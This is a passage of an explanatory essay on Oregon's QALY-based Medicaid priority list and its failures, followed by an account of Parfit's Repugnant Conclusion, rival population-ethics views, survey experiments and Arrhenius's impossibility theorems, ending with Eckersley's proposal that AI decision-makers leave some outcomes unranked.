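In 1989, Oregon's legislature voted to extend Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to everyone in the state below the federal poverty line, which officials expected to add about 118,200 people. To pay for this, the state would cover fewer treatments under Medicaid. A commission of eleven volunteers, five of them doctors, had to rank treatments by how much they would benefit the whole population, and legislators would then fund as much of the list as the budget allowed. The commission had to weigh small benefits to many people against large benefits to a few, as Parfit had done with headaches and migraines.

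The aim was not in dispute. According to Kitzhaber, in *Prioritising health services in an era of limits*, the reformers agreed that they wanted to improve, maintain or restore health, and that universal coverage and cost containment were not goals in themselves. So the commission first tried dividing the cost of each treatment by the health it would produce:

$$\text{cost per unit of health} = \frac{\text{cost of treatment}}{\text{improvement in quality of life} \times \text{duration in years}}$$

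The unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a worse state counts as a fraction of one, called its quality weight. If a treatment raises someone's quality weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, it yields 2 QALYs. Treatments with the lowest cost per QALY rank highest.

Weinstein and Stason had recommended a ratio of this kind in *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* (1977). According to Hadorn's *Oregon Priority Setting Process*, they held that ranking treatments by it produces the most health a given budget can buy. For example, if one treatment costs $100 per QALY and another costs $200, moving $1,000 from the first to the second loses ten QALYs and gains five. Ranking treatments this way is close to applying total utilitarianism to a health budget, with QALYs in place of welfare.

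### Where the figures came from

The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) ranks pairs of conditions and treatments, because a treatment's value depends on the condition it treats. The final list had 709 entries. To set the quality weights, interviewers telephoned 1,001 Oregonians and asked them to score symptoms and impairments from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). Needing glasses scored close to perfect health, and spending most of the day in bed scored very low.

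Doctors and other practitioners estimated what would happen to an average patient, with and without treatment, five years on. They gave the chances of death, of a return to the patient's former health, and of up to three impaired states. If outcome $i$ has quality weight $q_i$, and its probability is $p_i$ with treatment and $r_i$ without, then

$$\text{net benefit} = \sum_i p_i q_i - \sum_i r_i q_i.$$

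For example, suppose an illness kills half of untreated patients and the rest recover fully. If treatment raises the recovery rate to 95%, the net benefit is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

The commission never sent the resulting list to the legislature. Baron and Ubel (2001) recount in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* that the list ranked surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both potentially fatal, about the same as dental caps for exposed tooth pulp. Some retellings put the caps above the appendicitis operation.

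Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a dental cap costs $50 and improves a patient's quality of life by 0.1 for five years, while an appendectomy costs $5,000 and gives a patient who would otherwise die fifty years of full health.

$$\text{Cap: } \frac{\$50}{0.1 \times 5} = \$100 \text{ per QALY}$$

$$\text{Appendectomy: } \frac{\$5{,}000}{1 \times 50} = \$100 \text{ per QALY}$$

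An appendectomy does a hundred times as much good as a tooth cap but costs a hundred times as much, so the two rank equally. If caps cost $40, they would rank higher. A state with $5,000 left to spend would then pay for 125 caps and let the patient with appendicitis die.

### Bad inputs

David Eddy asked whether cost-effectiveness analysis had failed in Oregon, in an article that Baker (1999) later covered in a lecture. One defence of the method is that Oregon never tested it fairly. Baron and Ubel report that some experts blamed the list's failure on technical flaws and measurement error.

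The commission's account gives this some support. Its members found few conclusive studies of treatment outcomes, except for transplants and heart surgery, and little evidence about what happened to people who went untreated, so they relied on practitioners' estimates. One figure had to represent all the patients with a condition, and practitioners had to describe each impaired state by choosing one main symptom from a list and adding any limits on what the patient could do.

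Errors in such figures can move a treatment far up or down the ranking. If a cap really cost $200, its cost per QALY would be $400, and it would fall well below the appendectomy. When a ranking contains hundreds of noisy estimates, some treatments will rank near the top by chance.

The quality weights also affected the rankings, even in the revised list of 1991. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces a federal review that cites Oregon's own statistical analysis. According to that analysis, replacing all the survey's values with 0.5 would have moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

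Surveys of this kind may also exaggerate minor complaints. Baron and Ubel describe a study in which people rated life with a small cyst on the hand, which caused mild pain about once a month and did not limit what they could do. The average rating was 92 out of 100. This makes the cyst about a twelfth as bad as death, so curing thirteen people's cysts would count for slightly more than saving a life, if the benefits lasted equally long.

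Few people would accept an 8% risk of death to get rid of such a cyst. Interviewers using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility would have asked about that gamble, whereas Oregon's asked for a score. By the same check, the invented figures above imply that someone with fifty healthy years ahead of her should accept about a 1% risk of death to get a cap. If she would refuse, the weight probably overstates what the cap is worth to her, though she may also just be averse to risk. If the weight is too high, correcting it would improve the ranking. But if she would accept the risk for herself and still objects to letting one person die so that a hundred others can have caps, she is objecting to adding up benefits across people, and more accurate weights would not remove that objection.

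### The rule of rescue

David Hadorn, a doctor who advised the commission, argued in 1991 that the list failed because its cost-effectiveness calculation left out people's wish to give priority to treating life-threatening illness. He took the idea from the ethicist Albert Jonsen. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* traces it to a 1986 paper in which Jonsen observed that officials were willing to refuse, on grounds of efficiency, treatments that improve life but not treatments that save it. Jonsen called this the rule of rescue. He thought it had great moral significance, but *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes him describing the urge behind it as "more instinctive than rational".

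Baron and Ubel use an example to show how someone's rating of a condition may not match the trade-offs she would accept between people. She might place a condition halfway between death and normal health for a typical patient, giving it a weight of 0.5. Curing 100 people would then be worth as much as saving 50 lives. Yet she might prefer saving 25 lives to curing the 100, which implies a weight above 0.75. Some researchers would therefore ask people how many cures are worth one life and derive the weights from their answers.

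This keeps the sum but includes the priority for rescue in the numbers being added, much as a utility function can include an extra penalty for killing. The resulting list may be more acceptable, but the weights are harder to interpret, because a weight of 0.75 no longer measures how good life with the condition is for the person who has it.

Oregon's poor data cannot explain why similar calculations also met resistance in England. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service there, faced repeated public opposition when it applied a strict test of health gained for money spent. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* describes how health officials in Stoke refused to fund the breast cancer drug Herceptin for a patient in 2005 and then gave way under pressure. In 2009, NICE relaxed its threshold for life-extending treatments for patients near the end of life.

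Baron and Ubel suspect that many such reactions come from neglecting cost. In one earlier study, people chose between a road safety programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million and another that saved 30 lives for $12 million. Most chose the larger programme. But when researchers asked similar people how many lives the $55 million programme would have to save to be as attractive as the smaller one, they usually said more than 100, which implies that they valued the smaller one more. When choosing, people seem to focus on the most prominent feature, in this case lives saved.

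To see whether this could explain the reaction to Oregon's list, Baron and Ubel asked 70 people online to rate 16 treatments, taking cost into account. They then showed each person a ranking based on that person's ratings, with the costs listed, and asked which treatments should move. Forty-seven people wanted changes, and they tended weakly to move expensive treatments up (the average correlation was 0.11). But a tenfold increase in cost had lowered the ratings by only about 2.5 points out of 100, whereas in the ratio Oregon used, it makes a treatment look ten times worse. A second experiment also supported the complaint about inputs, since people wanted fewer changes if they had first considered whether each treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death.

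Poor cost data can't explain why people would revise a list based on their own ratings. The experiment shows that their judgements conflict, but not which judgement they should trust. A defender of cost-effectiveness can say that people forgot about cost when they looked at the list. Someone who favours rescue can reply that seeing the list made people notice something they had missed when giving their ratings.

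Both explanations of Oregon's result are probably partly right. With accurate weights, it might have taken 10,000 dental caps rather than 100 to match one appendectomy, and the list might not have caused a scandal. But as long as each cap does some good, enough of them will match the operation. The patient with appendicitis still gains nothing from other people's dental treatment, which is the point about the separateness of persons. Better data can make such trades rarer, but people who reject them in principle will still object.

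### Categories and hand adjustments

In response, the commission stopped comparing every treatment on one scale and sorted treatments into seventeen categories. Each commissioner scored the categories on their value to society, their value to a person who needs the care, and how essential they are to basic health care. Infertility treatment, for example, might get 10 out of 10 for its value to the individual but only 2 for its value to society. Staff then weighted and averaged the scores.

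Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery, such as appendectomy, came first. Dental treatment for tooth decay fell into the tenth category. Within each category, the commission initially ranked treatments by net benefit, without dividing by cost.

The new order gave rescue much more weight but did not always put it first. Maternity care came second, ahead of treatments that prevent death without restoring full health. The category boundaries were also rough. The commission classed an illness as fatal if it killed at least 1% of untreated patients, whether it killed one in a hundred or nearly all of them.

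Finally, the commissioners moved by hand any treatments whose positions seemed unreasonable. For instance, they reversed the order when treating a severe condition ranked above preventing it. They considered cost again at this stage, but as one factor among several. They later wrote that relying on the benefit and cost figures alone would have been a mistake.

### Disability and the federal refusal

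Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, but Louis Sullivan, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it on 3 August 1992. His department concluded that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's, contrary to the Americans with Disabilities Act. The papers Terdal reproduces give several grounds for this conclusion.

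One weakness was the telephone survey. People without a disability tend to underrate the quality of life of those who have one, and the commission had noticed that respondents who had experienced a health problem thought it less severe than those who had not. The commission might have fixed this by taking its weights from people who live with each condition.

But the department also rejected any method that deliberately rations care by associating disability with a lower quality of life. Suppose two operations cost the same and each give a patient twenty more years. The one that restores full health yields 20 QALYs, while the one that leaves the patient using a wheelchair, with a quality weight of 0.7, yields 14. The second would rank lower even if wheelchair users themselves chose that weight. Counting every year of survival as 1 would remove the difference, but then a treatment that only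 restored the ability to walk would score zero.

The department also objected to individual rankings. Liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis were at line 690, too low for coverage, while transplants for other cirrhosis were at line 366. The department found no medical basis for the difference. It told Oregon to redo the rankings without the survey, though the state could still consider the cost of procedures. Sullivan invited a revised application, and the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview* dates federal approval to 19 March 1993.

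### The list today

Oregon still ranks treatments, but cost now plays almost no part. Under the method in the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology*, each line on the list gets a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{category weight} \times \text{sum of impact scores} \times \text{effectiveness} \times \text{need for the service}$$

The impact scores cover healthy life, suffering, effects on the wider population and the vulnerability of the people affected. In two categories they also cover preventing later complications. Maternity and newborn care has a category weight of 100. Cost only breaks ties, so a treatment can rank above one that scores slightly lower and costs a hundredth as much. The list is therefore no longer designed to get the most health from the budget.

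The commission adjusts fewer than 5% of the lines by hand, compared with more than 70% under the previous method. This drop is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the commission also assigns the scores, as the National Academies' *Priority Setting and Value-Based Insurance Design* describes. Its members can put their priorities into the formula through the scores, which leaves little to correct by hand.

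Since 1 January 2025, state law has prohibited the commission, now called the Health Evidence Review Commission, from relying on QALYs in coverage decisions. Nieubuurt (2024) explains in *SB 1508 A Staff Measure Summary* that the commission also cannot rely on research that uses QALYs. Disability Rights Oregon calls the scores illegal and offensive in *Landmark Legislative Healthcare Wins for People with Disabilities*. An earlier bill failed after the Oregon Health Authority objected that it was too broad, according to The Lund Report's *Bill targets cost control technique critics call discriminatory*.

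In *Changes to HERC statute*, the commission's director, Gingerich (2024), draws a narrower distinction between QALYs and quality of life as patients report it. On this view, the commission can consider evidence that a drug relieves pain without converting the relief into a fraction of a healthy year. It still has to decide how much relief justifies a place above the funding line, the point on the list below which Medicaid usually does not pay. That line has not moved since 2012 (Oregon Health Authority, *Benefit Update*).

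The ranking will soon lose its main function. Federal officials have told Oregon that from 1 January 2027 it may no longer approve or deny coverage because of a treatment's position on the list (Oregon Health Authority, 2026). Some members of the group planning the change do not endorse this requirement, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *BUP Workgroup Recommendations*. The commission will continue to advise on which treatments are medically necessary, meaning that a patient needs them for diagnosis or treatment and that scientific evidence supports them. This definition does not require the state to consider what the same money could do for someone else.

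## The Repugnant Conclusion: a vast population with lives barely worth living

Oregon's commission compared treatments for people who already existed, but a utility function also has to rank world states that contain different numbers of people. Ranking them by total welfare leads to what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, 2006).

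Suppose population A consists of ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each.

$$10 \text{ billion} \times 100 = 1{,}000 \text{ billion}$$

Population Z consists of people with a welfare of 1. If there are more than 1,000 billion of them, Z has a higher total than A, so total utilitarianism ranks Z above A. Improving the lives in A further only raises the number of people Z needs. If everyone in A had a welfare of 10,000, Z would need just over 100,000 billion people.

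A life barely worth living has welfare slightly above zero, but such lives can differ. Petersen's *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion* takes two examples from Parfit. One is a drab life that is always slightly good but offers little more than potatoes and muzak. The other is like a roller coaster, with ecstasies that only just outweigh the agonies.

The surgeon's young man and the patient with appendicitis exist whatever anyone decides, and each would lose his life so that others could gain. In Parfit's case nobody need lose anything. Suppose a choice made today settles which of two populations, A or Z, will live in the distant future, and no individual would belong to both. If Z comes about, the people of A never exist, so nobody has killed them or taken anything from them. A side constraint against killing doesn't apply, and there is no victim whose separateness we could be neglecting.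 Anyone who thinks A is better must therefore object to ranking states by total utility, not to the means of bringing Z about.

Parfit argues that one population can be better than another even if choosing either would harm no one. A pregnant woman has an illness that will leave her child with a permanent disability unless she takes a simple treatment. Another woman has an illness that would have the same effect on any child she conceived now, but if she waits a few months, she will recover and have a healthy child. Most people think the pregnant woman should take the treatment and the other woman should wait. But waiting is not better for the child she would have conceived now, because that child would never exist.

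Parfit concluded that an outcome can be better even if it is better for nobody in particular. One simple explanation is that the best outcome contains the most of whatever makes life worth living, a principle that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. But a principle based only on average welfare would also favour waiting, because the woman has one child either way.

### The mere addition argument

Rejecting the sum does not end the trouble, because Parfit found another route to the same conclusion. It compares A with two other populations.

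| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 20 | 1,200 billion | 60 |
| B | 20 billion at 70 | 1,400 billion | 70 |

A+ seems no worse than A. The original ten billion are as well off as they are in A, and the extra people have lives worth living. A+ is unequal, but only because it has more people, and the inequality doesn't make anyone's life worse.

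B seems better than A+. It has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A. (This assumes that all three can be ranked, since "no worse" would otherwise not mean "at least as good".)

The argument can then start again from B, by adding 20 billion people at a welfare of 14 and then bringing everyone to 49. Each round doubles the population and reduces welfare by 30%. After thirteen rounds there are about 82 trillion people, each with a welfare of just under 1. None of the steps depends on the assumption that a higher total is always better, but together they lead from A to a version of Z.

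*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) gives a shorter version in which the original people also gain. In the first world, one million people have a welfare of 100. In the second, the same million have 101, and 99 million others have 1. In the third, all 100 million have 3. Everyone who would live in the second world has a selfish reason to prefer it to the first, and the third is better than the second in total welfare, average welfare and equality. So a world of 100 million people at 3 is better than a world of one million at 100. To avoid this result, we have to reject one of the two comparisons or deny that "better than" is transitive.

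### Averages and critical levels

One way to reject the first comparison is to rank populations by average welfare. A then ranks above Z because its average is 100 and Z's is 1, and A+ ranks below A because its average is 60. The average view gives the same rankings as the total view whenever the number of people is fixed, so it would not have changed the ranking in the surgeon's case.

Its rankings are much harder to accept when the number of people varies. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 100, and we can add either one person who will live in torment, at −100, or ten people with good lives, at 50 each.

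$$\text{Add one at } -100: \quad \frac{10 \times 100 - 100}{11} \approx 81.8$$

$$\text{Add ten at } 50: \quad \frac{10 \times 100 + 10 \times 50}{20} = 75$$

The average is higher with the tormented person. This is the kind of result that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, in which it can be better to add people whose lives are worth avoiding than people whose lives are worth living. In *Repugnant Conclusion*, Arrhenius (2013) also repeats Parfit's example of a single person living in constant torture. On the average view, a world with millions of people in very slightly milder torture would be better.

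Another approach, the critical-level view, keeps the sum but first subtracts a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare, so a life counts in favour of a state only if its welfare exceeds that amount. With a critical level of 10, each person in A contributes 90 and each person in Z subtracts 9, so no number of people could make Z better than A. The mere addition argument still works in its first two rounds, because the people added have welfare of 20 and then 14. It fails in the third, where they would have 9.8.

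This view leads to the Sadistic Conclusion as well. Suppose we can add either thirty people at 5 or one person at −100.

$$30 \times (5 - 10) = -150$$

$$-100 - 10 = -110$$

Adding one life of torment lowers the score less than adding thirty modest lives that are all worth living. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Gregory Kavka, is to count worthwhile lives below the critical level as neutral. The thirty people would then add zero to the score rather than −150, so adding them would be better than adding the tormented person. But if every life between 0 and 10 scored zero, a world with a billion people living at 9 would be no better than one with the same people living at 1.

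The critical level is also hard to set. If it is 10, people at 11 contribute 1 each, so a population of just over 900 billion of them still outranks the ten billion people in A. Raising the level to 40 avoids that result, but then adding people at 35, whose lives might be quite good, makes the world worse. Someone who finds Z repugnant because its people have so little may accept a low level. Someone who thinks no number of mediocre lives could make up for the loss of A will want a high one, and will have to treat adding many good lives as bad.

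### Limits on what numbers can add

On another group of views, each additional life counts for less as the population grows. These views imply that Noah had a much stronger reason to have children after the flood than we have today. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly. Suppose the first ten billion people count as 1, and each further ten billion count half as much as the previous ten billion. A then scores 100, and Z scores below 2 however many people it contains.

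When the population is already large, adding people barely changes this function, so the value of an outcome depends almost entirely on the average. The Sadistic Conclusion then follows for much the same reason as before. One could instead cap the total value of good lives and count bad lives separately, but then copying a good world enough times can make it bad. Suppose a million happy people are worth 100 in total, each further million adds half as much as the one before, and each tormented person always subtracts 1. A world with a million happy people and one tormented person scores 99. With 200 times as many people of each kind, the happy ones contribute less than 200 and the tormented ones subtract 200, so the score is negative. Capping the total harm of bad lives as well would prevent this, but then another million people in torment might hardly affect the score.

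Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, combine variable-value views with plausible estimates of how many people ever live and how well they live. They assume only that adding worthwhile lives is good in some cases where this is very easy to accept, such as when the population is small. They conclude that these views still have implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects total utilitarianism because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

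Parfit considered a different limit, based on quality: the best things in life might be worth more than any amount of lesser goods. He imagined Mozart's music disappearing in the move from A to B, Haydn's in the move to C and Venice in the move to D, until only muzak and potatoes remained. If no amount of muzak can make up for the loss of Mozart, Z contains less well-being than A, and it was a mistake to put both on one additive scale.

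Arrhenius found a difficulty with this view. Different kinds of day can be arranged in order from wonderful to drab, so that each is only marginally worse than the one before, perhaps by a pinprick in the thumb. If enough days of each kind could always outweigh any number of days of the kind just above it, we could replace the wonderful days with a larger number of slightly worse ones, and those with a still larger number of the next kind, until we had drab days that outweighed the wonderful ones. Anyone who denies that this is possible must accept that somewhere in the sequence, some number of days of one kind is better than *any* number of days of the next kind, which are only marginally worse. It is easy to picture the loss of Mozart as a sharp break, but a gradual decline in quality need not contain one.

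### Giving up transitivity

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. One version of this view ignores the welfare of anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes being compared. If A and Z have no members in common, this version ranks them as equal or doesn't rank them at all, whereas most people who find Z repugnant think A is better.

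In Huemer's example, the original people exist in all three worlds, so the view ranks each pair, but the rankings form a cycle. The second world is better than the first because the original million rise from 100 to 101. The third is better than the second because both contain the same 100 million people and the third has a higher total and more equality. But the first is better than the third because the only people who exist in both fall from 100 to 3.

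Philosophers such as Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have been willing to accept that "better than" is not transitive. They can accept two plausible comparisons, that A+ is no worse than A and that B is better than A+, without inferring that B is better than A. But no utility function can represent such a ranking, so there would be nothing to maximise.

Huemer defends transitivity with the sure-loss argument and with a second argument, about combinations. Suppose Ann's prospects in four unrelated parts of her life form a cycle, so that W is better than X, X than Y, Y than Z, and Z than W. Having W and Y should be better than having X and Z, because W is better than X and Y is better than Z. But having X and Z should also be better than having W and Y, because X is better than Y and Z is better than W. Each combination would be better than the other, which is impossible.

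Someone who accepts cycles may reject the rule about combinations, since it already assumes that a state's value does not depend on what we compare it with. But the rule is very plausible for unrelated goods. If one car is better than another and one city is better than another, the better car in the better city should be the better combination. Denying transitivity therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it requires giving up a principle that most people would find harder to abandon than their view of Z.

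### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer thinks we should accept that Z is better. He argues that the opposing intuition conflicts with several firmer ones and that we can explain why people have it even though it is wrong.

One explanation is that people imagine living in each world and naturally prefer A, which ignores how many people get to live. To include the numbers, we might imagine 1,001 billion possible people, of whom ten billion will exist in A and all will exist in Z. In A, each has about a 1% chance of a life at 100, for an average of 0.999. In Z, each is certain of a life at 1, which is slightly better, but only if never existing counts as a welfare of zero *for someone*. Harsanyi's theorem did not support that step, and Narveson would reject it. So Huemer has given a reason to distrust the intuition, but correcting for the bias doesn't settle who is right.

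The other explanation is that nobody can really picture such large numbers. Huemer, following John Broome, says that beyond a certain size they all feel much the same. He illustrates this with a joke about someone who is terrified to hear that the sun will burn out in five billion years, then relieved to learn the lecturer didn't say five million. If 1,000 billion people feel like no more than ten billion, we compare only the quality of life in each population, and A seems clearly better.

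The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks we misjudge the lives in Z. In his view, the lives of privileged people in rich countries are not much better than barely worth living. If he is right, people in Z live almost as well as those privileged people do, and Z doesn't sound so terrible.

Petersen doubts this. If a privileged life were only just worth living, a serious loss should make it not worth living. But a keen golfer who loses an arm may take up chess, enjoy it much less, and still have a life worth living. Tännsjö answers that members of a disabled people's organisation told him that, once they had adapted, their lives were no worse than before. Petersen accepts that this is often true but not that it always is. He taught philosophy to mentally ill people at a day-care centre, and all those he talked to said their lives were significantly worse than before the illness but still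 worth living.

He also points out that "barely worth living" is ambiguous. It might mean that each day is only slightly good, in which case a long life could contain a lot of welfare in total. Or it might mean that the whole life comes out just above zero, as it would if it were neutral except for a single pleasant moment. Privileged lives are nothing like that. Total utilitarianism implies the Repugnant Conclusion on either reading, so Tännsjö's reassurance covers only some versions of Z.

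Even if our lives are close to those in Z, we still have to choose between A and Z. Arrhenius imagines that everyone alive today has very low positive welfare. We could greatly increase the number of people at that level, or keep the population the same size and make everyone's life excellent. He thinks the second future is obviously better. Petersen, who is less sure, imagines a choice between giving your seventy-year-old father a drug that would make him very happy for another fifty years and having a child whose life would be about as good as yours. He doesn't find it obvious that you should choose the drug. His example makes a larger population seem more attractive, but it involves one new life that is as good as the father's present one. It takes a further step to accept that enough such lives could replace any number of excellent ones.

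### What people choose in experiments

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions to these cases. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested the reactions of several thousand people in nine online experiments. In the experiments on population size, they told participants to assume that there would be no overcrowding or shortage of resources.

In one experiment, 825 people compared populations with the same total happiness but different averages, such as 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 people at 40. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, those who saw happy populations averaged 2.28, a clear preference for the smaller, happier one. A strict total utilitarian would have answered 4. Only 47% of all participants recognised that the totals were equal, but the preference remained among people who got the calculations right.

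In another experiment, with 461 people, the civilisation with the higher total happiness had the lower average. Civilisation A always had 1,000 people at 100. The researchers asked some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think carefully. The table shows the average answers for happy populations, from 1 (A is definitely better) to 7 (the larger one is definitely better).

| Larger civilisation | First reaction | Careful reflection |
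|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People were willing to give up some quality of life for a much larger population, but not half of that quality. Going from 100,000 people to a billion barely changed their answers, as Huemer's explanation about large numbers would predict. But they already preferred the smaller group when the larger one had 100,000 people, about the population of a small city, and fifty times the total welfare, so difficulty with enormous numbers can't be the whole explanation. Some participants may also have been bad at multiplying. After reflection, people's answers moved towards the total view, but they still didn't adopt it.

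The researchers also tested mere addition directly, with 482 participants. They asked whether 1,000 people at level 100 would be better or worse than the same people plus another 1,000 at a lower positive level, living too far away for the groups ever to meet. When the extra people were at level 10, the average answer favoured leaving them out, both at first reaction (2.71) and after reflection (3.39). So the first step of Parfit's argument, which many philosophers find hard to deny, is not obvious to everyone. Yet the same participants tended to say yes when asked in general terms whether it is good for happy people to come into existence even if they are less happy than average.

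Participants' answers about unhappy populations are harder to defend. They tended to think that a world of 1,000 people at −100 would be improved by adding 1,000 more at −90. This raises the average but also increases the amount of extreme suffering. Yet when asked the general question, participants said that adding unhappy people was bad. These conflicts make it risky to treat any single answer as a considered moral view.

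None of the experiments included a population whose lives were barely worth living. Caviola and colleagues think people would probably reject Z, since they already rejected a billion people at 50. That seems a reasonable guess, but some people might reject Z because they misunderstood the welfare scale. In the experiment shown in the table, 159 of the 622 people recruited gave the wrong answer when asked what a welfare of zero meant, and 96 thought it meant extreme unhappiness. The researchers excluded all 159 from the main analysis. Anyone who made the same mistake about Z would be imagining a world of misery, which total utilitarianism also condemns. In a synthesis of two evaluations commissioned by The Unjournal, Reinstein calls the work a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think.

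### Whether a theory has to avoid it

For decades, researchers in population ethics generally treated avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a test that an acceptable theory must pass. Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers, including Tännsjö, Ng and Broome, rejected that test in a joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. Spears (2021), who also signed, explains that they had different reasons. Some believe the conclusion is true, some think it would be only one consideration among many, and others think the comparison makes no sense.

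Some readers of his announcement objected that the statement offers little argument and relies on its authors' prestige. One asked whether thirty equally prominent people who disagreed should now write their own paper. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position, and that joint statements about method are common in other fields. Another reader defended it by saying that the arguments were already decades old and could not have been published again as new research. The statement shows that experts no longer agree on the test, but it can't show that the test is wrong, especially since the signatories' reasons are incompatible.

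Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue more directly, in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, that no plausible theory avoids every form of the conclusion, and that other researchers missed this because they considered too few cases. The average view can illustrate the point. It ranks A above Z when each is the whole population, but suppose ten billion other people already live in torment at −100. Adding the ten billion people of A would raise the average to 0. Adding 2,000 billion people at 1 would raise it to about 0.5, so the average view now favours adding the barely good lives.

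If every theory has some such result, that alone can't rule a theory out. But the results may not be equally bad. The average view favours Z here only because so many people are already suffering, whereas total utilitarianism favours a large enough Z whatever else exists. Someone who objects to Z could still prefer the theory that implies it less often, or in less troubling circumstances. They would then have to weigh this advantage against the theory's other faults, such as the Sadistic Conclusion. Arrhenius has proved that no theory meets all of a set of apparently weak and plausible conditions, so some compromise is unavoidable. *More Lives Better Than Good Lives* (2026), a chapter in a collection of strange philosophical ideas, also finds that the Repugnant Conclusion is not easy to avoid.

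Budolfson and Spears add that policy rarely depends on whether Z is better than A. Their main example is climate change. Suppose birth and death rates moved immediately to the level at which the population eventually stops growing, a far larger change than any government could bring about. There would still be about nine billion people in 2050, compared with a projected ten billion, and carbon emissions would be only about 10% lower. They also argue that, under all plausible theories, emissions should fall as fast as is politically possible.

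That argument works because the feasible choices make little difference to the number of people over the next few decades. It doesn't extend so easily to the risk of human extinction, where the choice could determine whether vast numbers of future people ever live. If they never live, total utilitarianism counts all the welfare they would have had as a loss. The average view counts almost no loss if their lives would have been about as good as the average so far.

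## Eckersley's proposal to leave some outcomes unranked

Every known way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion has some other unwelcome result. Arrhenius (2000) showed why in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proving that no complete ranking of populations meets six modest conditions. He has since proved similar theorems from other lists of conditions. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley (2019) concluded that if no complete ranking is acceptable, a machine that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have one.

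### Four conditions that conflict

The simplest of Arrhenius's theorems has four conditions.

- **Quality.** At least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality aversion.** Take any number of people at a high level of welfare, and choose a middle level and a low level. If there are enough people at the low level, moving everyone to the middle level is at least as good as leaving them where they are.
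- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and all its members are better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone in a population better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make it worse.

Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a three-step proof that these conditions conflict. The populations below follow his steps, with invented numbers.

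| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| Small | 10 billion at 100 |
| Mixed | 10 billion at 101 and 1,990 billion at 1 |
| Vast-2 | 2,000 billion at 2 |
| Vast-3 | 2,000 billion at 3 |

Suppose Small is the kind of population the quality condition describes. In Mixed, the original ten billion are each slightly better off, and the extra people have lives worth living. Mixed is therefore at least as good as Small, by dominance addition.

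Moving from Mixed to Vast-2 takes 99 points from each of the ten billion and gives everyone else one point. Under inequality aversion, this is worthwhile if enough people gain, though the condition doesn't fix how many. If 1,990 billion is too few, we can add more. So Vast-2 is at least as good as Mixed, and by egalitarian dominance Vast-3 is better than Vast-2.

It follows that Vast-3 is better than Small. This contradicts the quality condition, which implies that Small is at least as good as Vast-3 because everyone in Vast-3 has very low welfare.

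Huemer's version of the mere addition argument is similar, but he defends the levelling step partly on the grounds that it raises the total. Inequality aversion requires less, since someone who gives no weight to totals could still think that enough gains to the worst off make up for the losses of a few. But as Thomas notes, the condition is appealing partly because of the idea that one can get from 101 to 2 in a finite number of small steps. Anyone who thinks that no amount of muzak can make up for the loss of Mozart will probably reject the condition.

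Dominance addition is also open to doubt. Parfit told Arrhenius that most people find it easy to believe that adding lives only just worth living makes a population worse. The six-condition theorem therefore does not assume dominance addition. Two of its conditions require the ranking to avoid the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. Another is that giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can outweigh making one person's life slightly bad instead of slightly good.

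Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not solve the problem. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes a Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also contains people in torment. If a billion people live at −100, adding just over 1,100 billion people at 1 gives a higher total than ten billion people at 100, so total utilitarianism ranks the population with the torment above the excellent one. His theorem replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with a ban on this worse result, and the conditions still conflict. Thomas found a mistake in the proof of one version but proved a slightly weaker result.

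### Four ways to keep a complete ranking

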